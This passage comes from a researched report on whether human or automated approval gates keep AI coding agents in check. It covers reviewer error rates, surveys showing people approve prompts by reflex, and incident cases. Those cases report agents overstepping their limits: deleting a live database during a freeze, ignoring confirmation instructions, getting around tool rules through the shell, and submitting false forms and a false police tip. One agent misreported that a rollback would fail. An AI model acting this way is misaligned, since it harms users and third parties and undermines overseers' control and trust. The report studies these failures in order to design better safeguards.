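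| Test | Product | Harmful or out-of-scope actions missed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by employees' agents | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic overreach and real requests | Codex | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous jobs, reviewed actions only | Claude Code | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous jobs | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
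| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous jobs | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous jobs | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

On the ambiguous jobs, Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the sound ones, so it did no better than random blocking. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three reviewers could tell the two kinds apart.

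Anthropic's 17% is based on 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the figure excludes any overreach that nobody noticed.

Whether a reviewer is worth using depends heavily on its error rates. In the electricity supplier's example, a reviewer with Anthropic's error rates is worth using if a harmful request costs more than about £5 on average, ignoring the cost of running the model. With the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Code, the threshold is about £800, higher than the £470 for a hurried employee. This assumes that every wrongly blocked request costs £5, though the cost is lower when the agent finds another route by itself.

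The miss rates are high because 132 of the study's 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results of the agent's earlier actions. In one job, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. A human reviewer who didn't already know the rules would have had the same difficulty.

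Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its false rejections from 42% to 2%. The other two reviewers improved as well, although Codex's still missed between 20% and 26%. (Claude Code's starting figure is 67% instead of 54% because its reviewer gave different verdicts on a second attempt. On the same 24 out-of-scope actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 on three occasions.)

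The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. Without it, 91 of 384 runs had ended with out-of-scope changes. When the agents repeated the jobs with the sentence included, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

Real users may not write instructions as good as the ones tested. The researchers took the sentences in their instructions from the answer key, so nothing was missing, and they didn't test incomplete instructions. When Yan let people write rules for an assistant, most chose "ask", which postponed the decision.

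### The case for keeping people

One objection to automated reviewers is that the agent and the reviewer may make the same mistakes. Claude Code's reviewer is another Claude model, and in the test of Qwen Code, a single model did both jobs. If both misread "old branches" in the same way, the reviewer won't catch the mistake.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent built to finish a job is under pressure to treat an approval gate as an obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. This seems right when the agent oversteps because it is trying to finish the job, but a separate reviewer doesn't help when both models lack the same fact. Using a different model as the reviewer may not help either. Yang and colleagues gave the original requests to nine models, and even the best arrangement missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the sound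 ones.

People don't reliably catch shared mistakes, at least when they are busy. Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. A person answering permission prompts would face much the same problem.

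Wang and colleagues' argument that only the user knows what they want is stronger, and the results on ambiguous jobs support it. But those results don't show that a person must approve every action, because the user could usually have supplied the missing fact in a sentence at the start. Asking once takes much less of the user's time than asking fifty times, and the user answers before approval fatigue sets in. Anthropic designed auto mode to encourage the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which makes it somewhat less likely to ask at the start.

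A reviewer that knows what the user wants may also approve unauthorised actions if it doesn't always require permission. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve either low-risk actions or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only of medium risk, and approved 16 of them. That policy may be sensible for preventing serious damage, but it's a poor way to protect consent, since a colleague whose files disappear has a complaint even if someone can restore them.

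Auto mode can also allow harmful actions that the user requests. *Ajar* (2026), an independent study of defences for AI agents, found that it allowed every action presented to it when the instruction came from the user. This is partly by design, because Anthropic's reviewer is meant to respect explicit requests. But an organisation can't rely on it to stop an employee who gives a bad instruction, and needs either a second person with the power to refuse or a fixed rule.

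Responsibility is harder to hand over to an automated reviewer, which can't lose its job, explain itself to a customer or answer to a court. However, a person who approves everything by reflex may be little more than a scapegoat. The organisation that chose the automated reviewer can answer for that choice, but auto mode is now the default, so in many companies nobody may have consciously chosen it.

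Anthropic leaves some decisions to people. Auto mode doesn't approve steps that a connected tool reserves for the user, or give approvals that an organisation requires for a connected service. Manual mode is the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Anthropic still wants people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. At launch, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

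That advice is sound, but users have to put it into practice. For example, an "ask" rule can make the agent ask the user before it publishes code. But Anthropic warns that such a rule matches the command as written, so a slightly different form of the same command won't trigger it. For a change that could take down a live system, it is safer not to give the agent the login at all, as Bindschaedler and colleagues propose.

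## What usage records, interviews and surveys show

Until mid-August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's records of these decisions cover far more people than any experiment. But nobody planted dangerous commands in these sessions, so the records show how often users approved requests but not how often approval was the right decision.

### Approvals and refusals in Claude Code

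When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In March, it had reported 93%.

Anthropic concludes that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Without the share of commands that were safe, the 97% figure doesn't show how often users approve by reflex.

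The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. People who write a rule allowing routine commands stop getting prompts for them, so the remaining prompts should be less routine. People who never refuse anything are probably the most likely to switch the prompts off. Both changes would tend to raise the refusal rate, yet it fell by more than half. Possible explanations include growing fatigue, models that propose fewer unwanted commands, and an increase in new users.

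Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting a job. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely than commands. That may well be right, but users also commonly reject a plan to ask for a different approach. A plan can miss what the user wanted in many ways, while few routine commands do any harm. Neither the 39% nor the 3% is therefore a detection rate.

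A survey suggests another reason for the gap. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan shows a misunderstanding in plain language before work begins, but it gives little protection against a prompt injection in a file the agent opens later.

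### Rules that stop the questions

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing rule that let commands run without an approval prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any command and "another 43%" had rules almost as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run almost any command. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about half of them did, or roughly a quarter of all users.

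About 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. This wider measure is less informative because it groups people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command with people who never see a prompt.

Permission checks were switched off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions. This is the most telling figure because it measures how often people work this way, not just whether they ever have. But it counts sessions rather than people, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. It also doesn't show where the agent was running. Switching off the checks is reasonable in a sandbox that holds nothing of value, but reckless on a laptop with a login to a live customer database.

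The 97% figure excludes actions taken by agents that run with the checks off, because those agents produce no prompts. People who use Claude Code therefore refuse less than 3% of everything it does.

### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

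The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such users are unusually keen and may have been more relaxed from the start than the average newcomer. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder jobs, which need more correction.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of Anthropic's five listed reasons is specifically about stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have stopped one. More interruptions are therefore good evidence that people are watching the agent, but weak evidence that they would notice a data leak.

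Monitoring an agent is also a poor substitute for requiring approval before it accesses critical data. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and stopping an agent after it has sent a customer table to an outsider doesn't recover the data.

### Why people say they approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people about their reasons. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them in Sweden and most at large companies. They turned the recurring answers into a survey, which 115 people completed, though only 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, so the sample doesn't represent programmers in general.

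Many of the reasons concerned the request itself. Almost everyone (98%) was more willing to allow an action that only reads, and over 80% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or the access had clear limits. About 57% were more willing when they trusted the tool or vendor. People were less willing when the action involved deletion (69%) or didn't match the task (67%).

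Other reasons had little to do with the request. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another said that with a three-hour deadline, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. A third had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

In the survey, where people could choose more than one answer, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Yet 70% of the same people said they pay close attention to permissions. The gap between 48% and 70% shows roughly how much such figures depend on the wording of the question.

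Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than from trust or a settled preference. This supports Bindschaedler and colleagues' objection to letting a system stop asking just because a user always approves. The interviews can't show what share of approvals happen for these reasons, since they rely on people's accounts of their own motives.

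A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing one action ("don't read my password file") and ruling out an approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

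### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues asked the same developers about reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions. Just over half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

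Across the seven kinds of action in the survey, the share of respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. The researchers point out that approving without close review can be sensible for familiar, low-risk actions. It's harder to defend for sensitive files.

One reason for the difference may be that reviewers can study a proposed code change as a list of edited lines and return to it, whereas they have to predict what a command will do. Developers who regularly read these lists also reported taking more care with four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to customer data.

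Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The result doesn't support the idea that a company can fix its approval process by circulating accounts of accidents. It also doesn't show that such accounts make people careless, since some respondents may be more candid, or readier to tick boxes, and so report both hearing of problems and approving things without close review. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had become more cautious after reading "horror stories".

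Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved AI-generated code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents produce.

All of these findings come from self-reports by paid volunteers. The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, 251 of them because people had finished suspiciously fast.

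### Who checks AI-written content

Outside programming, the evidence comes almost entirely from surveys. According to AI Native Landscape's summary of a March 2025 McKinsey survey, 27% of organisations review all generative AI content before using it, and a similar share review 20% or less. Professional services firms, where a mistake can lead a client to sue, were more likely to review everything. In surveys like this, one respondent answers for a whole organisation and may know its review policy better than how closely staff follow it.

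In McKinsey's latest survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people whether, among other practices, their organisation had "determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". The question covers only the organisation's policy on human review, so a respondent could truthfully say yes even if the organisation had decided that almost nothing needs review, or ignored its own policy.

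*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, draws on a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries. The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Among employees who use AI, 66% said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it.

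Respondents reported how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information": 34% answered "never", 24% "rarely", and 42% between "sometimes" and "very often". The 66% who had ever done so therefore include people who did it once or twice, perhaps for a trivial email, so the 42% is a better guide to regular habits. On questions about careful use, such as how often people verify output before using it, only about half on average answered "most of the time" or "always".

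Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* surveyed over 1,000 employed adults in the United States, and 35% said they review AI output rarely or only occasionally before using it. This is weaker evidence because Resume Now is a commercial résumé site, but the figure is not far from 42% despite the different question.

AI training doesn't clearly make employees more careful. In the Melbourne study, 63% of employees with AI training reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of those without it, and a difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. But trained employees were also more likely to check AI's work regularly (53% against 40%). Perhaps they use AI for more kinds of work and check only some of it.

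After adjusting for frequency of use, University of Melbourne and KPMG found no difference between industries in complacent or inappropriate use of AI, although journalism might be expected to do better because editors already read copy before publication. Media and communications was among the three sectors with the highest use of AI, at between 72% and 85% of employees. That category is much broader than newsrooms, and the samples weren't representative of each industry. The question also concerned individuals, and an editor may correct an unchecked paragraph that a reporter pasted in, so the result can't establish how many newsrooms have an editor check AI-written copy before publication.

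### Stated policy beside behaviour

Wu and colleagues' survey of developers allows the most direct comparison of policy and habit, because the same people answered questions about both. Requiring approval or a warning before risky actions was the most popular safeguard, at 63%. But 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, so at least 27% of the developers must be in both groups.

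| Stated policy or habit | Reported or recorded behaviour | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| 63% of developers require approval or warnings before risky actions (Wu and colleagues) | 64% of the same developers often approve some kind of action without close review | Yes, for at least 27% of them, unless they closely review the risky actions and wave through only the others |
| 22% of practitioners refuse to give blanket permission (Salerno and colleagues) | 49.5% of command-line users have a standing rule (Anthropic) | No, since different people can account for each figure |
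| 48% of practitioners read requests carefully (Salerno and colleagues) | Users approve 97% of permission prompts (Anthropic) | Not necessarily, since most requests may be harmless |

Nearly half of users say they read each request carefully, but in Anthropic's controlled experiment only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If the users' claim were accurate, far more testers should have refused. The testers had less to protect, and Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they take more care over risky requests. Even so, the gap is a reason to treat people's own estimates of their attention as an upper limit.

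Usage records sometimes suggest more human oversight than surveys do. ISACA, an association of technology auditors and security specialists, reports in *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* that 36% of respondents said humans approve most AI actions in their organisation before execution. Another 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said people step in only when alerted, and 20% didn't know. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way.

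Most of this disagreement probably comes from differing definitions. Anthropic counted any human involvement, so a programmer who tells an agent to fix a bug could count as involved without approving anything. Anthropic treats its result as an upper bound because Claude, which made the classifications, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the actions also came from software engineering. ISACA's question is closer to what an approval gate does, but respondents answered from impressions, and one in five could not answer.

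In Anthropic's data, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. The loose definition of involvement is less likely to distort this comparison. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people are less involved in the work that is hardest to check.

Better logs would help an organisation compare its policy with its practice. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents wanted lasting records of what agents had done. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agents' actions.

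Employees put some company data into AI tools without going through any approval step. In the Melbourne study, 48% of employees who use AI had uploaded company information, such as financial or customer records, to a public AI tool. Breaches of this kind were most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on it (56%), and least common where there was no policy (33%). This doesn't mean that bans cause breaches, because employers may introduce bans in response to an existing problem, and one of the survey questions was about breaking the employer's policy, which is hard to do where none exists. But a ban clearly doesn't stop the practice by itself. At the electricity supplier, the manager could restrict the agent to three columns of the customer table while a colleague pastes the whole table into a free chatbot.

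## Incidents in which approval was missing, ignored or ineffective

An employee who pastes the whole customer table into a free chatbot bypasses the approval step for data access, so no reviewer can refuse. Many reported accidents with AI agents also happened without review, because nobody had to approve the action that did the damage. In other cases, the approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, the reviewer lacked the facts or didn't look, or the agent did something other than what the reviewer had approved.

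After an accident, a company needs to know whether approval was missing, ignored or ineffective, because training reviewers to read more carefully will not help if the agent never asked for their approval.

### 290 reports of damaged files

The largest collection of cases concerns coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that misused their access to files. Of these, 205 were bug reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They read 100 reports to define their categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and then checked its labels by hand.

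Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a working attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage.

User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports (36%). Zhong and colleagues class 80 of these as "auto-approved" and 31 as cases where the permission prompt gave the user too little information, with six in both groups. "Auto-approved" means that the user had switched on a mode, often called YOLO mode, in which the agent runs everything without asking. The researchers argue that these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

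The study did not set out to classify failures of approval, but some of its categories come close.

| What failed | Closest category in the study | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| There was no gate | The user had switched off permission prompts | 80 |
| The gate was only an instruction | The agent did not follow an instruction from its user | 56 |
| The reviewer saw too little | The permission prompt did not reveal what the command would do | 31 |
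| The reviewer approved without checking | None | – |
| The action differed from the approved one | The agent used a typed command to get around rules on its other tools | 77 |

The match is loose because the 56 unfollowed instructions include some unrelated to approval, such as always putting file names in quotation marks. One report can also appear in several rows.

None of these numbers measures how often gates work. Suppose 1,000 dangerous commands reach permission prompts. If users refuse 900, at most 100 accidents can be reported, and the 900 refusals don't appear on GitHub. If users refuse only 100, there are more accidents to report, but each report reads the same. Readers can't judge how well a gate works without knowing how many dangerous commands people refused.

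The reports probably also overrepresent permanent losses, because people are more likely to complain about a loss they can't undo. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved at least some permanent loss. In 8% of the cases where the study could tell, the affected user never noticed the problem, and security researchers reported it instead. These cases typically involved an agent sending passwords or other login details to an attacker. The true share is presumably higher, since users can't report what they don't notice.

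### No gate at all

In one of the 290 reports, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In that case the user had removed an approval step, but in a Philadelphia incident there had never been one. On 18 July 2026, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, visited a police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The agent filled in and submitted the form for one of the murders.

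Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields empty.

Nobody at Anthropic had to approve the tip before it went out. It did no further damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent. A White House statement says Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so the company apparently didn't know about the tip for most of that time.

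An agent that carries out tasks on random live websites will eventually encounter a form, and the obvious point to require human approval of what it has written is just before it submits the form. A reviewer could have refused this tip without any special knowledge, since a language model can't have seen anyone in the area.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed that week. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of the company's test models had sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official there said the model hadn't broken into any department systems.

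Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of the results, but it's less reassuring about the safeguards. In these two cases, spam filters and case officers at the organisations that received the forms limited the damage, providing a check that Anthropic hadn't.

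#### Tests that reached real systems

An approval step can also be missing because the people in charge believe it is unnecessary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside company had built the tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Tests like these normally run without a person approving each step, which is reasonable when the models cannot reach real systems.

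Audits after the event can also miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test sessions and found three break-ins. That search had missed a set of sessions, and in August the company found a fourth break-in, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

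The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately enabled internet access when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

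Unlike most incident reports, this one gives the number of attempts, which implies a rate of 21%, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 35%. But the rate comes from a hacking exercise in which the testers had disabled the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so an agent that writes tariff letters should do far less harm.

#### What changed

The Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic has changed its training to make this behaviour less likely, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is more dependable than asking someone to approve every form, because a model can't send anything to a real website it can't reach. But it doesn't help a business whose agent has to use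 real websites.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated gate for tests as well. A classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The police tip might have passed this check, since the model was supposed to use websites and didn't have to escape from anything.

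The White House now says that AI companies must disclose incidents like these immediately. Curi and colleagues note that its statement didn't make clear what would happen to a company that didn't disclose them. If companies comply, more incidents will become public, so a rise in reported incidents won't necessarily mean that agents have become more dangerous.

### An instruction instead of a gate

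In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. His project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It ran the command without showing it to Lemkin, whose approval the change required.

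Much of what newspapers repeated about the case came from the agent itself. When Lemkin questioned it, it produced a confession that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty and had violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. A language model generates an explanation like this in the same way as any other text, so the confession is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. The deletion itself is better established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which the live service uses.

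The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database wouldn't work. He tried it and recovered the data. He later said he should have challenged the claim.

Anyone who supervises an agent through its own messages can be falsely reassured or falsely led to despair in this way. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, gave a false account in 11%, and recognised the damage and apologised in only 21%.

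Yan mentions a similar case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirmation and didn't stop when she told it to. Both safeguards depended on the agent following her instructions.

A real approval gate holds the action whether or not the model follows its instructions. In these two cases, approval depended on the model stopping to ask each time. Zhong and colleagues identify two ways this can fail. In 38 reports, the agent had the user's instruction but ignored it. In 28, the software had dropped the instruction when it shortened a long conversation. Ten reports involved both. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that the software had dropped.

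Written instructions can work. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one sentence stating the limits kept every agent within them. Incident reports collect the cases in which such instructions failed. An instruction that works 999 times in 1,000 is good enough for the layout of a letter, but far too unreliable to protect a database that the agent could erase in seconds.

Replit's fixes suggest that the company reached much the same conclusion. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its tools for restoring earlier versions, and build a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. He also offered Lemkin a refund. Separating the databases limits the damage an agent can do even if it ignores every instruction, and the planning mode gives users a freeze that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

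### When the reviewer saw too little

In the 31 reports of uninformative prompts, the software did request approval. One prompt was for permission to run "python3 setup.py", a routine command for installing a program. Approving it allowed whatever code the file contained to run, but the prompt showed none of that code. The command that fooled most players of scalex.dev's browser game worked the same way.

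Zhong and colleagues also show an approval prompt that Codex produced after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt contained a multi-part script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result, but part of the script was cut off on the screen. The user could choose to approve the command and never see a prompt for "sed -i" again. That command edits files in place, so the user could have given the agent standing permission to rewrite other files.

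Even a more careful reader would have struggled with some of these prompts. In the researchers' example, a programmer approves a command to build a program from its parts, one of which comes from an attacker. While the build runs, the attacker's part reads the programmer's private login key and changes the settings of the command line. The prompt shows the build command accurately but no sign of either effect. To catch the attack, the programmer would have to inspect every outside component before every build, which hardly anyone does.

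To fix this, they propose showing users what a command did to their files instead of asking them to predict it. They built a file system called YoloFS, which holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can run the build without approval, but the changed settings don't reach the user's real files. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system asks before allowing it and names the file the command is trying to open.

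The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight of them, the agent detected the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent treated the changes as part of the job, but they remained on hold, so the user could still have prevented the harm by rejecting them. The test does not show whether a busy user would have done so. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer decisions from the user than the ordinary arrangement and did as well, with a success rate of 99%.

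This moves approval from before a command runs to the end of the session, so it suits files better than messages, which can't be unsent.

### When nobody checked the text

The best-known failures of content gates involve mistakes that the reviewer could have found in minutes. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief and cited court decisions that didn't exist. He wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague signed the brief, and that signature was the gate. The judge found that the colleague hadn't read any of the cases cited, and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

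The airline's lawyers discovered the problem when they couldn't find the cases. They had a strong reason to look each one up. The colleague who signed had worked with the author for years and trusted him. That trust was reasonable for the author's own research, but the colleague also applied it to AI-generated text.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, which had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many of these cases involve people without a lawyer, who had nobody else to read their filings. Like the 290 reports, the database misses inventions that went unnoticed. Some courts have responded with rules on AI-assisted filings.

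In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 titles, 10 of which were invented and attributed to real authors. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and hadn't checked it. The list was part of a supplement that the newspaper had bought from King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to many papers. The Sun-Times newsroom hadn't reviewed the supplement. The Philadelphia Inquirer also published the list.

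The writer, the supplier and the newspaper could each have reviewed the content before approving it. The Sun-Times had assumed that the supplier edited its own material. Looking up 15 titles in a library catalogue would have taken perhaps 15 minutes, so the time needed for review can't explain the failure. Each organisation could believe that another was responsible for the check. King Features stopped working with the writer, and the Sun-Times said it would tighten its rules for outside material.

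The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte was responsible for checking the report, and the department that commissioned it accepted it and published it in July 2025.

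Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the field, spotted the false references. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October that disclosed the team's use of a generative AI model. The firm also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed. Even if that is true, readers who find invented sources have little reason to trust the conclusions drawn from them.

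In both the New York and Australian cases, an outsider with relevant knowledge did the checking that the official reviewers had skipped. That is encouraging for documents that opponents or specialists will read, but they won't read a letter about a customer's tariff. The customer can't easily look up the correct rate and may pay the wrong bill for years.

Comparable cases of people approving a destructive command without reading it are harder to find, although the experiments and interviews suggest this happens often. Someone who clicked "yes" probably has less reason to publish the story than someone whose agent never asked, so the rarity of such reports shouldn't count as evidence that people read permission prompts.

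### When the agent did something else

Refusing or restricting one action doesn't always prevent its result. In 77 of the 290 reports, agents used the shell, which runs typed commands, in ways that the rules on their other tools didn't cover. For example, if a rule stopped an agent from opening a password file with its file reader, the agent could still display the file with a typed command. Agents could also use typed commands to delete files that the rules stopped them from deleting with other tools.

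Many products try to close this gap by also checking the text of typed commands against lists of dangerous and harmless ones. This method failed in 52 reports. Blocking the usual command for deleting files doesn't block the many others that have the same effect, including a line of Python. Attackers have also added options to commands on the harmless list to make them overwrite files or run hostile code.

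Sometimes an agent intends what the user wants but issues a command that does something else. One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~). On many systems an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command erased that directory instead. A reviewer who had agreed to delete the file would not have been agreeing to erase the home directory.

The clearest case of substitution comes from Anthropic's October disclosures. 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝家丑* (2026), a Chinese news report based partly on The New York Times, quotes the company's explanation. An unreleased research model had the job of filling in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake, the model went to the website that hosts the official form and submitted it there. Its instructions had explicitly ruled out submitting the form. (Anthropic hasn't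 named the agency, so this may or may not be the same case as the visa applications.)

Whoever set the task had approved work on a harmless copy of the form. The model filled in the real one instead, which made a false submission to a government. Both versions ask for the same details, so a reviewer could have noticed the difference only by checking the web address.

Anthropic says most of the behaviour it reported was "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. In other cases, the model got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a token (a digital pass), or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In the cases involving a fee or token, the model bypassed the data owner's control over who could read the data.

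Developers also want agents to persist after a refusal, as when OpenAI's agents found a safer route. Such persistence is acceptable if the new route avoids the harm and not just the refusal. An agent that isn't allowed to delete a shared folder can reasonably delete its own files instead, but it shouldn't delete the same folder with another command. A gate can distinguish these cases if it tracks the folder, but not if it checks only the command's wording.

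In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, a separate program holds the login and carries out only the approved version. This would prevent many such substitutions, but it would not have stopped the visa applications, because the State Department's form is open to the public and the model needed no login to send it. Anthropic could have stopped the model only by controlling which websites it could reach.

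## What laws and professional rules count as human review

In Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer signed a brief without reading the cases it cited. Some rules would count a signature like that as human review, while others require the reviewer to know the subject and check the facts. None of the rules in this section limits how many items one person may review in a day.

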